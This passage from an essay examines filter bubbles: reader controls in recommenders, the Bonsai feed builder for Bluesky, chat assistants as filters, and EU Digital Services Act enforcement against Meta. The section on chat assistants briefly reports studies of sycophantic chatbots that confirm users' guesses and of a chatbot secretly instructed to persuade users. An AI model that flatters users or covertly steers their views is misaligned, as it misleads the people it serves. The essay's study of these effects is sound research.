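| Middle third | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Most extreme third | −0.01 | −0.40 |

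People who started with partisan articles used the sliders to get milder ones, and people who started with mild articles moved somewhat towards the extremes. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues suggest that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot". This is only a hint, because each cell of the table has about 17 people and none of the three differences between the groups passes the paper's stricter threshold for testing several outcomes at once.

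The sliders did not make the recommendations more varied. The researchers measured variety as the entropy of the five slant scores, scaled from 0 to 1, and it fell by 0.16 in the group that could only vote and by 0.17 in the group with sliders. Recommendations can become milder and narrower at the same time. If a fifth of a reader's articles come from each of the five positions, their extremeness is 1.2 and their variety is 1. If half are instead at 0 and a quarter each at −1 and +1, extremeness falls to 0.5 and variety to about 0.65. The slant slider also controlled only the average slant, so a reader could not ask for one left-wing and one right-wing article about taxes.

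Both groups agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives. The researchers then showed the people who could only vote a chart of the slants of the articles they had read, and that group's agreement dropped substantially. That drop is the clearest evidence that readers became aware of a bubble. An hour with the sliders did not have the same effect. People with sliders felt better informed about how recommenders work but enjoyed the system less.

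### Feeds that readers choose or describe

Bluesky lets users choose among whole feeds. Following shows posts from the accounts a user follows, Discover is the company's own ranked feed, and any user can build custom feeds that others can adopt. Two outside tools, SkyFeed and Graze, let people build feeds from rules about accounts, keywords and reactions. The rules can be exact, but writing them takes time and some technical skill.

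El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, tried to remove that obstacle. Bonsai, which they developed at Princeton, lets a Bluesky user describe a feed in ordinary words. It then works in four stages:

1. A language model turns the description into a list of suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
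2. The software collects recent posts from those sources.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions, and the software drops any post that scores 0.
4. The software orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, with the balance the user has picked.

Bonsai does not use the user's own likes and replies to rank posts. In the earlier example, a cyclist's angry reply to an argument against a cycle lane could bring her more such posts, but with Bonsai it would not. One participant said it was a relief to reply and repost without worrying about the effect on the feed.

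Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. To check whether the feeds followed instructions, the researchers had people rate a sample of posts from 14 of the feeds. The raters judged 70 per cent relevant, 16 per cent irrelevant, and 7 per cent to be posts the instructions should have excluded.

Participants used the system both to widen their reading and to narrow it. One was pleased to get articles from newspapers he or she did not usually follow. In 15 of the 36 feeds, participants asked for less of something, such as outrage, polarising content or any mention of the United States. Another participant wanted trustworthy and neutral sources, but added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Writing a rule down made the choice visible to the person making it, and a third participant found this uncomfortable,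 remarking that ordinary feeds create echo chambers anyway, but that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

The effort put many people off. Four of the fifteen participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, five were content with their first attempt and changed little, and six were disappointed and either gave up or started again with a different feed. Nine had used only the Following feed before the study, although all fifteen had volunteered to test a feed builder. All but one were academics, so most people would probably make less effort than they did. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that hardly anyone uses to justify leaving its main feed unchanged. Their study did not measure the range of political views in the feeds, so it cannot show whether the feeds did more to widen that range or to narrow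 it.

### Chat assistants as filters

A reader who asks a chat assistant about a contested question gets one written answer instead of a list of links. The assistant has selected and condensed the material, and she may not see what it left out. Her question reflects her views, so the answer can too, even if the assistant has no stored data about her.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared chat assistants with ordinary search. In their first experiment, 115 people each looked up one of three American disputes, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. Some used a search engine, some a chat assistant, and some a chat assistant that cited its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each subject, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

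People who used the chat systems asked more one-sided questions. Someone who might type "universal health care cost" into a search engine can ask an assistant why universal health care costs too much. In a second experiment, with 213 people, the researchers gave some assistants an opinion, and people asked even more one-sided questions when the assistant shared their view. The narrowing therefore began with the reader, before any software had selected anything, which is closer to selective exposure than to Pariser's filter. These were first-generation assistants, though, and researchers have since studied different questions.

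*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is that three numbers must rise, and the user guesses that they must rise by two. If the chatbot offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14, both examples fit the rule and her guess, so she grows more confident and never learns that 1, 5, 20 also fits the rule. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. People in both groups found the rule less often and felt surer of themselves than people who saw random examples. An assistant can do the same with politics if it answers a leading question with accurate facts that all support one side.

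Assistants that remember their users come closer to a personalised filter. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed with people more when they had the context of earlier conversations. Readers may prefer this agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one at 4.47. Given the choice, some people would presumably pick the flattering assistant.

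The effect on opinions may still be small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot with secret instructions to argue for or against universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. After five weeks only a third of participants had discussed the subject with it, and 40 per cent never did, even after the researchers added prompts about money and economics. This limits what the null result can show, but it also points to a difference from a feed, which can show people subjects they never asked about, while an assistant mostly has to wait for the user to raise them.

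In a survey experiment from the winter of 2025–26, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they had been warned that it leaned towards the other party. Such a warning protects a reader from propaganda, but it also gives her a reason to dismiss a good argument, much like the distrust that sustains Nguyen's echo chambers. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied the party identity and position of a chatbot that argued with Democrats and Republicans, and found that conversations that went against people's expectations of the parties reduced polarisation.

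### The right to switch the filter off

The European Union gives readers a legal right to some control over the filter. Article 27 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. These include the most important ranking criteria, according to Reviglio and Fabbri's *Navigating the Digital Services Act*. The law firm Freshfields says platforms need not disclose every parameter or its weight, so a platform can comply while publishing far less than X does. Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking to let readers easily switch between them at any time. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option "which is not based on profiling", meaning one that does not use data about the reader to predict what she wants.

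The law lets platforms keep the personalised feed as the default. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament, wanted platforms to switch it off unless users asked for it, but *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* reports that her proposal failed. The default matters a lot in practice because most people keep it, as most participants in the X experiment had done. Article 38 also does not require the alternative feed to show varied viewpoints, so a chronological feed satisfies it even if the reader follows only people who share their views.

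According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the personalised feed whenever the user closed them. In April 2025, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam, shortly before the Dutch parliamentary elections.

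On 2 October 2025 the district court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the option easy to reach. The judges reasoned that having to choose again on every visit causes "choice fatigue". According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. They went live on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though about 4 per cent of users had to wait longer.

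On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, although it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in full proceedings. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's objection that Instagram hid the choice behind a small downward arrow beside "For You", saying that users know what such an arrow means. It also set aside a complaint that the chronological version lacked useful functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. In May 2026 Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts.

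Meta changed its apps only for users in the Netherlands, as EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* notes, so users elsewhere in the EU depend on regulators. On 5 May 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations, described in its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). One concerns whether users can easily reach and change the option, and the other whether the design steers them away from it. Meta could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its turnover. The European Commission has not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), Fabbri adds, and its latest steps against Meta concern other duties. On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content, and on 3 December it issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements.

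The Commission has gone further by challenging the design of personalised feeds. In July 2026, its preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook listed highly personalised recommendations among their addictive features. On 6 November, its preliminary findings on TikTok described a "rabbit hole effect", in which users who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). It also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok can still contest these findings. If they stand, they would support Pariser's complaint about control, but the case is about mental health and doesn't show any effect on political views.

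### Whether a chosen bubble is acceptable

In *EU regulation of recommender systems in the Digital Services Act*, ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, asked legislators for both more user choice and more diverse exposure. These aims can conflict, because a reader with full control can narrow her feed much more than a platform that is only trying to hold her attention would. Facebook's ranking in 2014–15 removed only a little of the cross-cutting news that people's friends had posted. If Bonsai perfectly followed an instruction to leave out conservative outlets, those outlets' share of the feed would fall to zero.

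There is a good case for letting a reader filter out opposing views. If she writes her own instructions, she both sees the filter and chooses it, so by Pariser's standard her feed is more like a subscription to a liberal newspaper. She has to leave out nearly everything anyway. She may also have reasons that no platform could guess, such as a relative in a war zone, or years of arguing with strangers about whether people like her deserve equal rights. Otherwise somebody else has to decide which opposing views she should see and how many, and nobody has found a neutral way to do that. The Dutch court similarly treated the freedom to choose a recommender as part of the freedom to gather information, which it thought elections depend on.

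The case against reader control is that one person's reading choices also affect other people. Suppose a town of 10,000 people must decide on a plan, and the better decision would save each resident an hour. Reading the strongest argument from the other side would take Ellen five minutes and raise the chance of the better decision by one in 10,000. On average she gains about a third of a second, so she has little selfish reason to bother, but the town as a whole gains an hour. If every resident reasons as she does, each will choose sensibly for themselves and the town will be worse off. The numbers are invented, and a misleading argument could lower the chance of a good decision, but the gap between private and public benefit doesn't depend on the exact figures. Sunstein's concern about shared experiences has the same structure, since one person's Daily Me does society almost no harm, but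 the harm might be considerable if everybody had one.

A reader's consent to a filter is weaker than it looks, because she cannot know what she is missing and an instruction she wrote in January still applies in June. Someone who asks for "no politics" during a bitter election may later miss news of the council's plan to close the local library. The people whose writing is filtered out also lose readers without having agreed to it.

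I find the public-loss argument convincing for decisions that people make together but weak for most other subjects, since a feed without football, for example, harms nobody. Even for shared decisions, it does not justify taking control away from readers, because they would then be back with a filter they did not choose. Platforms could instead let instructions expire, or show readers what their instructions have removed. One Bonsai user asked for something similar, a count of the posts the system had collected and dropped. The chart in the study by Liu, Shivaram and colleagues changed what people believed about their reading, but they saw it only after the last article, so it is unknown whether it would have changed what they read next.

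The effects of these controls also depend heavily on how many people use them. More Americans say they prefer chronological feeds than ranked ones, but saying so is easier than changing a setting. Switching off the ranking also does not remove accounts that people followed because of it. Fabbri asks whether people will use the control the law promises them, and in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how often people switch to the option without profiling. If this is rare, few people will create their own bubbles or get any benefit from the right to leave the platform's. Systems like Bonsai could increase use by making feeds easier to build. One participant with long experience of building feeds estimated that Bonsai did in five minutes what would otherwise have taken him hours.
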